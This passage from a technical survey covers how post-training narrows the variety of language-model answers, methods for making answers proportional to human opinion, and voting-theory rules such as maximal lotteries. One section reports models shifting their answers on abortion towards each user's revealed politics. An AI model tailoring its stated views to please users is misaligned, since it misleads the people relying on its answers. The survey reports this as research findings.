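Of 2,150 responses about time from the original study, 90.2% compared it to a river. The next most common comparison, a thief, appeared in 4.5%, followed by a long tail of rarer ones. But people have also compared time to a river since ancient times, and neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them. The evidence therefore shows that models repeat popular ideas, but not whether they do so more than people would.

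Jiang and colleagues also tested how closely automated scores of responses match human opinion. They collected 31,250 human judgements (18,750 quality ratings and 12,500 comparisons), with 25 people judging each item. They compared the average judgements with scores from six reward models, scores from four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. All three kinds of score matched human opinion less closely where raters disagreed most, and also where responses were about equally good. Part of the drop among equally good responses would occur with any imperfect score, because close averages are hard to rank. Still, if a reward model gives different scores to two responses that people like equally, post-training will magnify the difference.

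### Dilemmas that divide people evenly

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with human answers. They wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and had ten people choose between the actions in each. In one dilemma, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does asks whether to admit it. Each of 25 models, instructed to recommend one action, then answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words at temperature 1.

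Where people were evenly divided, a model gave its most common recommendation in more than 91% of its 20 replies on average. Fair coin tosses would average about 59%, because 20 tosses rarely split exactly in half. Switching to another assistant would seldom give a user a different opinion. Across single replies from ten models of different families, the average agreement was at least 83%, compared with about 62% for ten coin tosses.

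This advice is one-sided. The models were instructed to commit to an answer and not hedge, so the test shows what happens when a user insists on a recommendation. When people were evenly split, there was no majority for the models to follow. Even when eight of the ten people agreed, the strongest models gave the majority's answer only a little over 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, recommended that the manager admit the fear, although nine people in ten would have hidden it. Taubenfeld and colleagues present the human split as a diagnostic and don't argue that an assistant should sample its advice from it.

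### Training a model towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated the effect of training on a particular view, which none of these comparisons does. They trained models towards one side of a disagreement and tested them during training. Their multiple-choice questions were based on six dimensions of cultural difference described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as collectivism to individualism. Each question presented an everyday situation and two reasonable actions, one for each end of a dimension.

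The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, which made twelve runs per model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. For testing, they held back every question about work or family and a third of the others. At each checkpoint they measured three things:

- **Default:** which action the model chose when the prompt gave no perspective.
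- **Steerability:** whether the model followed an instruction to answer from a stated perspective. A question counted only if the model could follow both sides, each in a separate prompt.
- **Recognition:** whether the model could identify the action that expressed a stated perspective, again for both sides.

The models' default answers changed first. Early in the first pass through the training data, the fine-tuned models already chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. This also happened on work and family, topics not covered in training, and even where a model had originally leaned the other way. In some of the RLHF runs, the researchers flipped the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate raters who disagree. Defaults collapsed to the trained side across the training set-ups they evaluated.

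Steerability fell more gradually. At first the models could take whichever side the prompt requested, but with further training they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the prompt. Steerability fell further when the KL penalty was weaker. The decline came later in free-form answers. Some models that no longer picked the opposing action could still argue for it in their own words, until more training weakened that ability too.

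Dierking and colleagues found that when models failed to follow an instruction, it was mostly because they couldn't tell which answer fit it. Their ability to recognise the fitting answer often fell at nearly the same rate as their steerability, and they rarely followed both perspectives on questions where they had failed to recognise them. On a smaller set of questions, models recognised the right action but didn't choose it.

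The researchers then took the final Llama 3.1 models, whose steerability and recognition were both near zero, and trained them briefly on recognition questions with correct answers. Both measures rose to over 90% on the held-out questions, and the models largely kept their one-sided default. The speed of the recovery suggests that the opposing view was still in the models after the earlier training but had become hard to access. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so practice with that wording may explain some of the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability.

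Commercial post-training combines many goals, so these results don't measure how much steerability any released assistant has lost. They show that a model's default view and the range of views it can express are separate properties, so a developer could accept a single default view and still preserve the model's ability to argue the other side on request. For developers who want to change the default, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which trains a model towards a chosen mix of views.

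### How training data affects variety

Training examples can matter as much as the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, with 16 responses to each prompt. It used embeddings to measure how much the responses varied in meaning. The table gives the change at each training stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

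| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line learned from about 2.3 million worked examples that came from only two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, so its 38% shortfall in variety after fine-tuning was a partial recovery from the Think model's larger one. It lost the most variety during DPO. Making the Think models answer without their written reasoning didn't restore variety, so the narrowing came from what they had learned.

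Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. This check is not possible for contested questions, which have no answer key. On prompts about contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety in meaning.

If narrow examples narrow a model, examples from a whole population should widen it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this with the collision ratio:

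R = chance that two model answers match / chance that two people's answers match.

In the street poll, two residents drawn at random agree 41.7% of the time. If a model always answered "support", its answers would always match, giving a ratio of 2.4. If it gave the three answers equally often, they would match a third of the time, giving a ratio of 0.8. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and one below 1 means too much, which Skobelev and colleagues call over-dispersion.

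The researchers tested four small post-trained models on questions from three large opinion surveys, with prompts that described a demographic group. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then fine-tuned all four on real respondents' answers. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Smaller datasets could move the median further from 1. The median for Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to 1, rose to 2.2 on one survey before it fell back.

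Researchers compared the structure of programs written by four models with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. The two Qwen models varied more than the human programmers and the two Gemma models varied less, with median ratios of model to human variation from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1, the human level. Very small models trained from scratch on an artificial language were, on average, too varied when trained on the smallest datasets and too uniform when trained on most of the larger ones.

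A little algebra explains why either error is possible. Let p be the share of people who give an answer and b the model's error on that share, so that the model gives the answer with probability p + b. Then

model's chance of a match − people's chance of a match = Σb² + 2Σpb.

The first term is never negative, so any error tends to make answers more alike. The second is negative when the model gives too little weight to common answers, and it can outweigh the first. For example, if a model split its answers 38/30/32 on the street poll, two of its answers would match only 33.7% of the time.

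Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the size of this difference can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. At a divergence of 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A model that learns the human distribution closely enough must therefore vary its answers about as much as people do. This is consistent with the collapse that reward training produces, because here the training target is the full set of people's answers.

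### Current models on political disputes

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three models with downloadable weights in 7,500 scripted conversations. In most of them, the user revealed an opinion through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. In others, the user revealed nothing before asking.

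When the user had revealed nothing, GPT-5.5 declined to take a position on abortion in 2% of its answers, Grok in 98%, and the other four models in all of them. GPT-5.5's initial answers averaged 6.8 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda counts a reply as declining if it describes the sides without endorsing one, so this category mixes hedged answers with reports of the range of views. For example, Google's Gemma 4 first gave long accounts of both sides, much like the "both" replies of 2024, and under pressure responded that the question had no objective answer.

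Some models changed their answers to suit the user. GPT-5.5 averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash declined to answer 76% of the time, but when it answered, it averaged 8.2 with strongly liberal users and 0.1 with strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of those to everyone else. Many users received answers close to what they already believed. Pooled across users, such answers could look like a proportional sample of public opinion, but in a proportional sample a user's own view would not affect the answer they received.

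How readily the models took a position depended on the topic. All six took a side on pineapple on pizza, and their answers shifted towards the user's taste. Five of the six gave firm answers on climate change and Nazism, regardless of who was asking. DeepSeek answered most users on Catalan independence, while Claude declined 96% of the time.

The kind of request may matter too. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write essays, posts and other texts about 107 policy proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. Combining each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three framings produced 148,302 responses. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, whereas in the other study GPT-5.5 was the readiest to take a position on abortion. The two studies used different versions and topics, so the contrast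 is only suggestive. Grok stood out most on migration, crime and gender. All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, but after a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

### Varied wording and varied opinion

A model's responses can vary in wording without varying in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the Think line's score for varied wording on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measured by wording alone, the stories would have seemed more diverse after post-training.

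Embeddings have the opposite weakness when used to measure opinion. "The city should close these streets" and "The city should not close these streets" share a topic and differ by one word, so their embeddings can be close despite the opposed opinions. The Olmo study therefore also used a program that detects contradictions. On contested topics, the Think line's responses still tended to contradict one another after their embeddings had converged, but the Instruct line's responses no longer did. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions came from different viewpoints or from confusion. The 78% loss of variety in meaning may therefore overstate the loss of variety in opinion.

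Embedding measures of variety can also rise when there are few new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding measure of variety across all the models nearly tripled. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores for opinions can also mislead. Timoneda points out that three different systems could all average 5 on a ten-point scale: one that declines every question and receives the midpoint score, one that gives everyone a balanced answer, and one that agrees with each user. The collision ratio has a similar flaw, because it ignores which answer has which share. If a model gave "support" 42% of the time, "neutral" 48% and "oppose" 10%, its ratio for the street poll would be exactly 1, even though it would badly misreport the residents' views.

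Any measure that only compares separate replies also misses variety within a reply. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 replies offered several. On the street question, a model that gave every user the same accurate summary of the poll would have a collision ratio of 2.4, the same as a model that told every user to support the policy.

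## Training and prompting a model to answer in proportion

Ordinary post-training moves a model away from proportional answers, such as a 48/10/42 split on the street question. A developer who wants proportional answers has to change the training examples, the training objective or the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on survey shares

The most direct method trains the model on the shares themselves. For one survey question, let P(v) be the share of people who chose option v, and Q(v) the probability that the model gives it. Training minimises a loss called cross-entropy:

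−Σ P(v) log Q(v).

This sum is the entropy of people's answers, which measures how divided they are and doesn't depend on the model, plus the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. The loss is therefore smallest when the model gives each answer as often as people do. On the street poll, a model that does this has a loss of 0.95. A model that gave the three answers equally often would have a loss of 1.10, and one that answered "support" 98% of the time and split the rest evenly would have a loss of 2.40. Fine-tuning on individual residents' answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey respondents, minimises the same loss on average. But if every training example were "support", the loss would keep falling until the model gave no other answer.

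*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) applied this loss to a small model, Llama-3.2 1B, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Jo measured error by the Wasserstein distance along the answer scale. Before training, the mean distance over all the questions was 0.22. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, so the model had not simply memorised the shares.

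Adjusting the temperature helped less. The best single temperature for all questions reduced the distance only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the true shares for every question. Training on one topic also improved results on another in nearly every pairing of eight topics. One of the largest improvements was on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics.

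As a side effect, the model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell on nearly all the subjects that Jo plotted, perhaps because training on answer letters made its choice of letters less clear-cut on other tests. Although the model had learned to choose letters in proportion, its free-form replies showed no discernible change, even to Jo's questions about the death penalty and universal healthcare.

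Jo also trained the model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, in which 100 people respond to a prompt such as "Besides books, name something people read." (Magazines got 49 answers and newspapers 43.) This worked less well, reducing the total variation distance on unseen questions by only 7 percentage points, to 0.67. The model's general knowledge improved, but it lost much of its creative ability. It cut off about one story in three, and its jokes stopped before the punchline, probably because it had learned from the game-show data to end a reply after a few words.

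### Giving variety its own weight

Few questions come with survey shares, and most preference data consists of comparisons between responses. Soft Preference Learning, in which Slocum and colleagues weight variety separately from closeness to the reference model, works with such comparisons. It maximises

expected reward + α × H(model) − β × H(model, reference).

H(model) is the entropy of the model's responses, and H(model, reference) is a cross-entropy that grows when those responses are improbable under the reference model. Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary penalty. If a share p of raters prefers one response to its only rival, the best possible model gives it a probability proportional to

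π_ref^(β/α) × p^(1/α).

At α = 1, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a high power, so the model again answers in proportion to them, apart from the reference model's influence, which is weak when β is small. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, the reference model gives A only 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Ordinary post-training would make the model give A more than 99.99% of the time. With α at 1, the odds of A are (1/9)^0.1 × 4, or about 3.2 to 1, so the model gives A 76% of the time.

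Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose a related method, preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term. In the formula above, this sets α to 1 and β to 0, so the model gives A exactly 80% of the time, however often the reference model gives it. But the reference model also keeps the text fluent. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, almost all of them nonsense. Without the reference model, the nonsense would crowd out sensible replies unless the reward model scored it hundreds of points lower. Xiao and colleagues also develop a conditional version of preference matching and test their approach by fine-tuning language models.

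The trained model answers in proportion to people's views only if the reward model's assumptions about raters hold. With more than two responses, the formula uses the share of people who rank each response first, and it assumes that this share can be inferred from comparisons. In the street poll it can't, because partisans on both sides rank the hedge second, which lets it win its comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons gives the three replies almost equal scores. With α at 1 and no influence from the reference model, the trained model would support the policy 33.6% of the time, hedge 37.8% and oppose it 28.6%, although only 10% of residents are neutral.

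Slocum and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 and compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised temperatures. They argue that α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Ordinary temperature acts on each token, and at 1.4 it already filled one sample story with non-words. Soft Preference Learning traded off quality and diversity better than ordinary temperature on all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures, and better than every sampling method they tried on six of them.

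The added variety also helped with hard mathematics. On the hardest grade-school problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% when both had 128 attempts at each problem, and it matched DPO's result with only 84. DPO did better on easy and medium problems because repeating the most likely approach usually worked. Soft Preference Learning also reduced overconfidence on two multiple-choice tests.

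These experiments measured variety and accuracy, and they don't show that a model's answers matched a population's. At β = 0.1, full proportionality requires a whole-response temperature of 10, which is close to the highest setting tested, and quality declined at high settings.

### Setting a target for each view

A developer could also leave the reward alone and fix how often each view appears. Dierking and colleagues do this with stance-distribution matching. They group responses by the stance they take, choose a target share for each stance, and maximise

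expected reward − β × (divergence from the reference model),

subject to the condition that the KL divergence from the model's stance shares to the target is at most a tolerance ε. The target could be the 48/10/42 split of the street poll, or any other mix the developer prefers. For any tolerance above zero that the ordinary trained model exceeds, a second penalty with a suitable weight κ on the same divergence has the same solution. (Dierking and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty weight. Here a larger β still means a stronger pull towards the reference model.)

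They prove in their first theorem that the constraint changes only how often each stance appears. If ordinary training makes one supportive reply twice as likely as another, it stays twice as likely under the constraint. The proof splits the divergence from the ordinarily trained model into a part for the stance shares and a part for the responses within each stance. The constraint applies only to the shares, so the second part is zero in the best solution.

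The second theorem gives the new shares. Each is proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w, where w = κ/(β + κ).

Suppose ordinary training gives 99% of replies to one side and 1% to the other, the target is 50/50, and the two penalties have equal weights (w = ½). The new shares are in the ratio √(0.99 × 0.5) to √(0.01 × 0.5), or about 9.95 to 1, so the model is still very one-sided, at 91% and 9%. The shares become 61% and 39% if κ is nine times β, and 51% and 49% if κ is a hundred times β. With a tolerance of zero, they match the target exactly.

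The formulas apply to each prompt separately, but estimating a model's shares for one prompt takes many replies. The training procedure therefore pools stances over all the prompts on a subject:

1. A language model judges which prompts are relevant to the subject.
2. The model being trained writes eight replies to each prompt.
3. A second judge places each relevant reply on a seven-point scale between two opposing stances.
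4. The program keeps a running count over roughly the last 256 judged replies and gives extra reward to stances that appear less often than the target requires.

Dierking and colleagues argue that pooling suits real use, where what matters is how often each perspective appears across all the questions that raise it. But they acknowledge that a model could then answer each question one-sidedly, as in the tram line and parking charge example, as long as its answers to different questions lean in different directions. The pooled method therefore doesn't guarantee distributional pluralism, and it isn't covered by the two theorems.

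In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded answers on one side of one cultural dimension and set target shares for answers on another. In the first run, the share of answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence from the target on individualism fell only from 1.12 to 0.67. Many questions in the second run involved both dimensions, so the reward and the target conflicted. The researchers invented the target shares rather than taking them from a real population.

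### Equalising good answers

MARA, the correction by GX-Chen and colleagues, has a different aim. It gives every sufficiently good answer the same probability. The method picks as an anchor the good answer that the reference model finds most likely, then sets the reward of every other good answer to

reward of the anchor + β × log[π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(answer)].

In the exponential formula for a perfectly trained model, the added term exactly cancels the reference model's preference. For example, if the reference model gives one of two equally good answers 90% of the time and the other 10%, then at β = 0.1 the rarer answer needs a bonus of 0.22 to become equally likely. When the researchers trained a small chat model on open-ended requests, it gave an average of 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of reply, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 3.9 under a comparable standard method.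 The smaller gain could be due to chance.

Equal probabilities suit a request for a metaphor or a baby name, but on the street question, if all three replies counted as good, MARA would give each a third of the time, tripling the share of the neutral view. MARA also equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than of views, so if a model had fifty good ways to argue for the policy and five to argue against it, supportive replies would appear ten times as often. Stance-distribution matching avoids this by grouping replies by stance before counting them.

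### Asking for several answers at once

For verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numerical probability. A program can then choose one according to those probabilities. A developer who wants rarer answers can ask only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

Verbalized sampling relies on the idea that a collapsed model's most typical output depends on the prompt. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the model returns its most typical joke, but if the user asks for a distribution of jokes, the most typical reply is itself a varied list. In tests on poems with the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3, the base model scored 45% for diversity. After DPO, it scored 11% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Human judges rated pairs of jokes 1.8 with ordinary prompts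 and 3.0 with verbalized sampling, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and their quality suffered less.

Making a model's answers more varied doesn't make them proportional to how many people hold each view. Zhang and colleagues asked models to name US states, and ordinary prompts mostly produced California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down probabilities for the states, the averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Applied to opinions, this would weight each view by how often people write it down, so residents who never write about car-free streets would have no weight.

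A more direct test of whether models match human proportions used conversations in which one person asks another to donate to a children's charity. Models played the person being asked and chose among candidate replies at each turn. GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling reproduced the spread of real donations about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations.

### Stating a distribution and drawing from it

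Verbalized sampling works because a model can often describe a distribution that it can't sample from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. In 200 separate calls, it answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, prompting for one draw per call produced mean total variation distances of 0.43 to 0.52 from the target, compared with 0.03 when prompting for the distribution.

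It is easier for a model to describe a range of answers than to sample from it in proportion. A description is right if the model's most probable reply is right, and post-training makes a model good at producing that reply. Sampling in proportion requires the model to give each answer the right probability. To sample A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the model has to give A a score about 0.85 above B's, the natural logarithm of 7/3. On some tasks, GPT-4o's gap was more than 14. Reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2.

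Post-training widens the gap between how well a model describes a distribution and how well it samples from it. In the OLMo-2 family, the mean distance from the target rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. More training on ordinary text didn't have this effect. A Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction data scored 0.17, compared with 0.20 for its base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned version. Base models aren't reliable samplers either, as all three that Jang and colleagues tested failed on the targets with five unequal options.

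The gap affects researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They usually describe a person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer, and repeat this for many different people. On 100 Pew questions with 100 such personas, the combined answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from the real shares. Asking for the shares directly in one call reduced the distance to 0.22. The personas added little variety of their own. On 57% of the persona-question pairs tested repeatedly, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Shuffling the options and rewording the question reduced the persona method's error by 21%, but the added variety came from the model's sensitivity to wording. Even a distance of 0.22 means that more than a fifth of the probability is assigned to the wrong answers. The survey task is also harder than repeating a 70/30 split from the prompt, because the model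 has to estimate what people think.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to close the gap. Before this training, the model gave heads a probability of 68% when told to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, so the error was present before any draw. For five of six common families of distributions, it could nearly always name the family and its parameters. But when it wrote out the probability of each outcome, the figures were as wrong as its draws. Verbalized sampling therefore did little for this model, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more.

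Their training builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of replies to one prompt and learns to repeat those that score above the group's average. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every reply then has the same score and none is above average. The researchers instead give each reply the score

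2 × (target share of its answer − share of the other replies with that answer).

Suppose a group of 64 replies to the street question contains 60 in support, 2 neutral and 2 opposed, and the target is 48% support, 10% neutral and 42% opposed. Each supportive reply scores 2 × (0.48 − 59/63), or −0.91, while each neutral reply scores +0.17 and each opposing one +0.81. The next update therefore makes opposition more likely and support less likely. Without GRPO's subtraction of the group's average score, the expected update would reduce the sum of the squared gaps between the model's shares and the target. The subtraction adds a slight pull towards fewer answers, and this pull weakens as the group grows.

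The table shows results on 100 distributions from families that were not used in training. Excess distance is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58% | 51% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58% | 51% |
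| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58% | 51% |
| Cross-entropy on the target shares | 0.406 | 48% | 28% |
| Score for each reply | 0.376 | 58% | 53% |

Cross-entropy matched the training distributions more closely, but it damaged the model's general ability, as it had in Jo's opinion experiment. Scoring each reply avoided most of that damage. In another experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on prompts that stated the shares of opinion in a country or of colours in an urn. This training removed 80% to 92% of the excess distance on new prompts of the same kinds. When they left out the shares and the model had to infer them from context, the training removed 56% to 69%. The MMLU score fell by about 2 points. The method needs a finite list of answers, so it doesn't yet apply to essays or conversations.

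For a question with reliable poll figures, a developer can avoid the problem by using ordinary software to choose the view. The software can draw "support", "neutral" or "oppose" with probabilities of 48%, 10% and 42%, then tell the model which view to express. The probabilities are exact if the model follows the instruction. This relies on steerability, and Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training can destroy it.

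### Telling disagreement from carelessness

A method that reproduces raters' choices in proportion also reproduces their mistakes. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, two raters disagreed 37% of the time. If every comparison had the same split, this could be because about three quarters of raters truly preferred one response and a quarter the other, or because everyone preferred the same response but chose at random in about half of the comparisons. Either way, the ratings would split 75.5/24.5. Proportional training would reflect a real minority view in the first case, but in the second it would make the model give, about a quarter of the time, a response that nobody prefers.

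A reward model trained on single ratings can't distinguish these cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect such noise is one reason full proportionality performed worse than a partial correction.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate the two. If the disagreement is real and everyone answers carefully, people always agree with their own earlier answers, although two different people agree only 63% of the time. If the disagreement comes from coin tosses, people agree with themselves no more often than with each other. In general, when a fraction c of ratings are coin tosses, a person repeats an earlier choice with probability

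(1 + (1 − c)²)/2.

If raters repeat their own choices 90% of the time, then c, the share of ratings made at random, is about 0.11. Removing half of c from each side of the 75.5/24.5 split and rescaling gives 79/21, which is a better target for proportional training than the raw split.

The correction has limits. Raters who remember their first answer will look more careful than they are, so the second request should come later and show the responses in a different order. The test also counts a change of mind as carelessness, and it misses raters who always pick the longer response without having a view on the content. Careless answers can also lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters were more permissive about harmful prompts, and treating their careless answers as fair coin tosses and subtracting them would leave that lean in the target. A developer would first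 have to measure the lean by comparing the inconsistent raters' choices with everyone else's.

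## What voting theory says about one winner and a lottery

A proportional split is one way to turn people's preferences into replies. Voting theory compares such rules by treating each possible reply as a candidate and each person as a voter who ranks the candidates. If we again assume that partisans on both sides of the car-free streets poll rank the neutral reply second, neutral beats support by 52 votes to 48 and opposition by 58 to 42. Support beats opposition by 53 to 47.

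### The street poll under different rules

Plurality elects the option that the most people rank first, which here is "support". A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. Here the Condorcet winner is "neutral", although only 10 residents rank it first.

Random dictatorship picks one voter, each with equal probability, and adopts that voter's first choice. It returns support 48% of the time, a neutral answer 10% and opposition 42%, as distributional pluralism requires.

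A maximal lottery is a random choice over options that no other option or lottery beats in expected majority margin. Neutral's margin over support is 52 − 48 = 4 points, and its margin over opposition is 16 points. If one person always proposes neutral and another draws a proposal from the 48/10/42 split, neutral's expected margin is

0.48 × 4 + 0.10 × 0 + 0.42 × 16 = 8.64 points.

The proportional split therefore loses to neutral and isn't a maximal lottery. In this poll, the only maximal lottery returns neutral every time.

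| Rule | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 48% | 10% | 42% |

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that a maximal lottery picks one option with certainty exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. With only two options, it always picks the majority's choice, even if the majority is 51%.

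Neutral wins because the residents' views lie on a line. If everyone prefers replies closer to their own view, the median view beats any view to its right because the median voter and everyone to the left prefer it. By the same reasoning, it beats any view to its left. On such questions, a maximal lottery gives every user the median view. That reply is a hedge if the median voter is neutral, but it would be support in a town with 51% in support, 10% neutral and 39% opposed.

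### A cycle in which the maximal lottery mixes

Suppose the city has closed a street and asks 100 residents what to put there. They rank three options as follows:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Market | Playground | Garden |
| 35 | Playground | Garden | Market |
| 20 | Garden | Market | Playground |

The market beats the playground by 65 to 35, the playground beats the garden by 80 to 20, and the garden beats the market by 55 to 45. Every option loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

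With three options in a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin is 60 points between the playground and the garden, 10 between the market and the garden, and 30 between the market and the playground, so the market gets 60%, the playground 10% and the garden 30%. Against a rival who always proposes the market, this lottery loses by 30 points when it draws the playground and wins by 10 when it draws the garden. The expected margin is −0.10 × 30 + 0.30 × 10 = 0. The lottery also breaks even against the other two options.

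Random dictatorship would pick the three options 45%, 35% and 20% of the time, matching their shares of first choices. The maximal lottery picks the playground only 10% of the time, although 35 residents rank it first, and the garden 30% of the time, although only 20 do. Choosing to use a lottery therefore does not commit a developer to representing views in proportion.

Cycles seem to be uncommon in real elections. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters and preferences based on distance, in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Language models can produce far more than 50 replies to a prompt, so cycles may be more common among those replies, though many of them are rewordings of the same answer.

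### The guarantees and weaknesses of each lottery

Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying about their preferences, because a person's ranking matters only if that person is drawn. No other rule both has this property and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option. Brandl and colleagues trace the proof to a 1977 result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard.

Random dictatorship can still serve people badly on average, because it ignores second choices and strength of feeling. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that its total benefit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The loss is modest in the street poll, where the neutral reply averages 0.64 and random dictatorship 0.52 if partisans rate a hedge 0.6 on the earlier scale.

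Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule of their kind with two forms of consistency:

- **Population-consistency:** if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group may choose it too.
- **Composition-consistency:** adding variants of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, and the variants share their probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

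No rule that excludes genuine lotteries has both properties. The original proof describes an electorate by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to elections with a finite number of voters, but the proof still requires an unlimited supply of possible options.

Composition-consistency is useful for language models because they produce many wordings of the same answer. In the 51/10/39 town, the number of ways to phrase the hedge could change which reply a reward model scored highest. A maximal lottery would return support regardless of that number, because 51 residents prefer it to every version of the hedge. Random dictatorship also keeps extra wordings from affecting the other options, but it doesn't fully satisfy composition-consistency. If the model had two supportive replies, random dictatorship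 would use only supporters' first choices to determine how often each appeared, whereas composition-consistency would also count opponents' preferences between them.

A lottery that follows majorities can change suddenly when a few people change their views. If three neutral residents became supporters, support would beat neutral by 51 to 49, and the maximal lottery would switch from always neutral to always support. Under random dictatorship, the chance of choosing support would rise by three percentage points. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) finds the same sensitivity when the mix of a population shifts, and proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

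### Nash learning from human feedback

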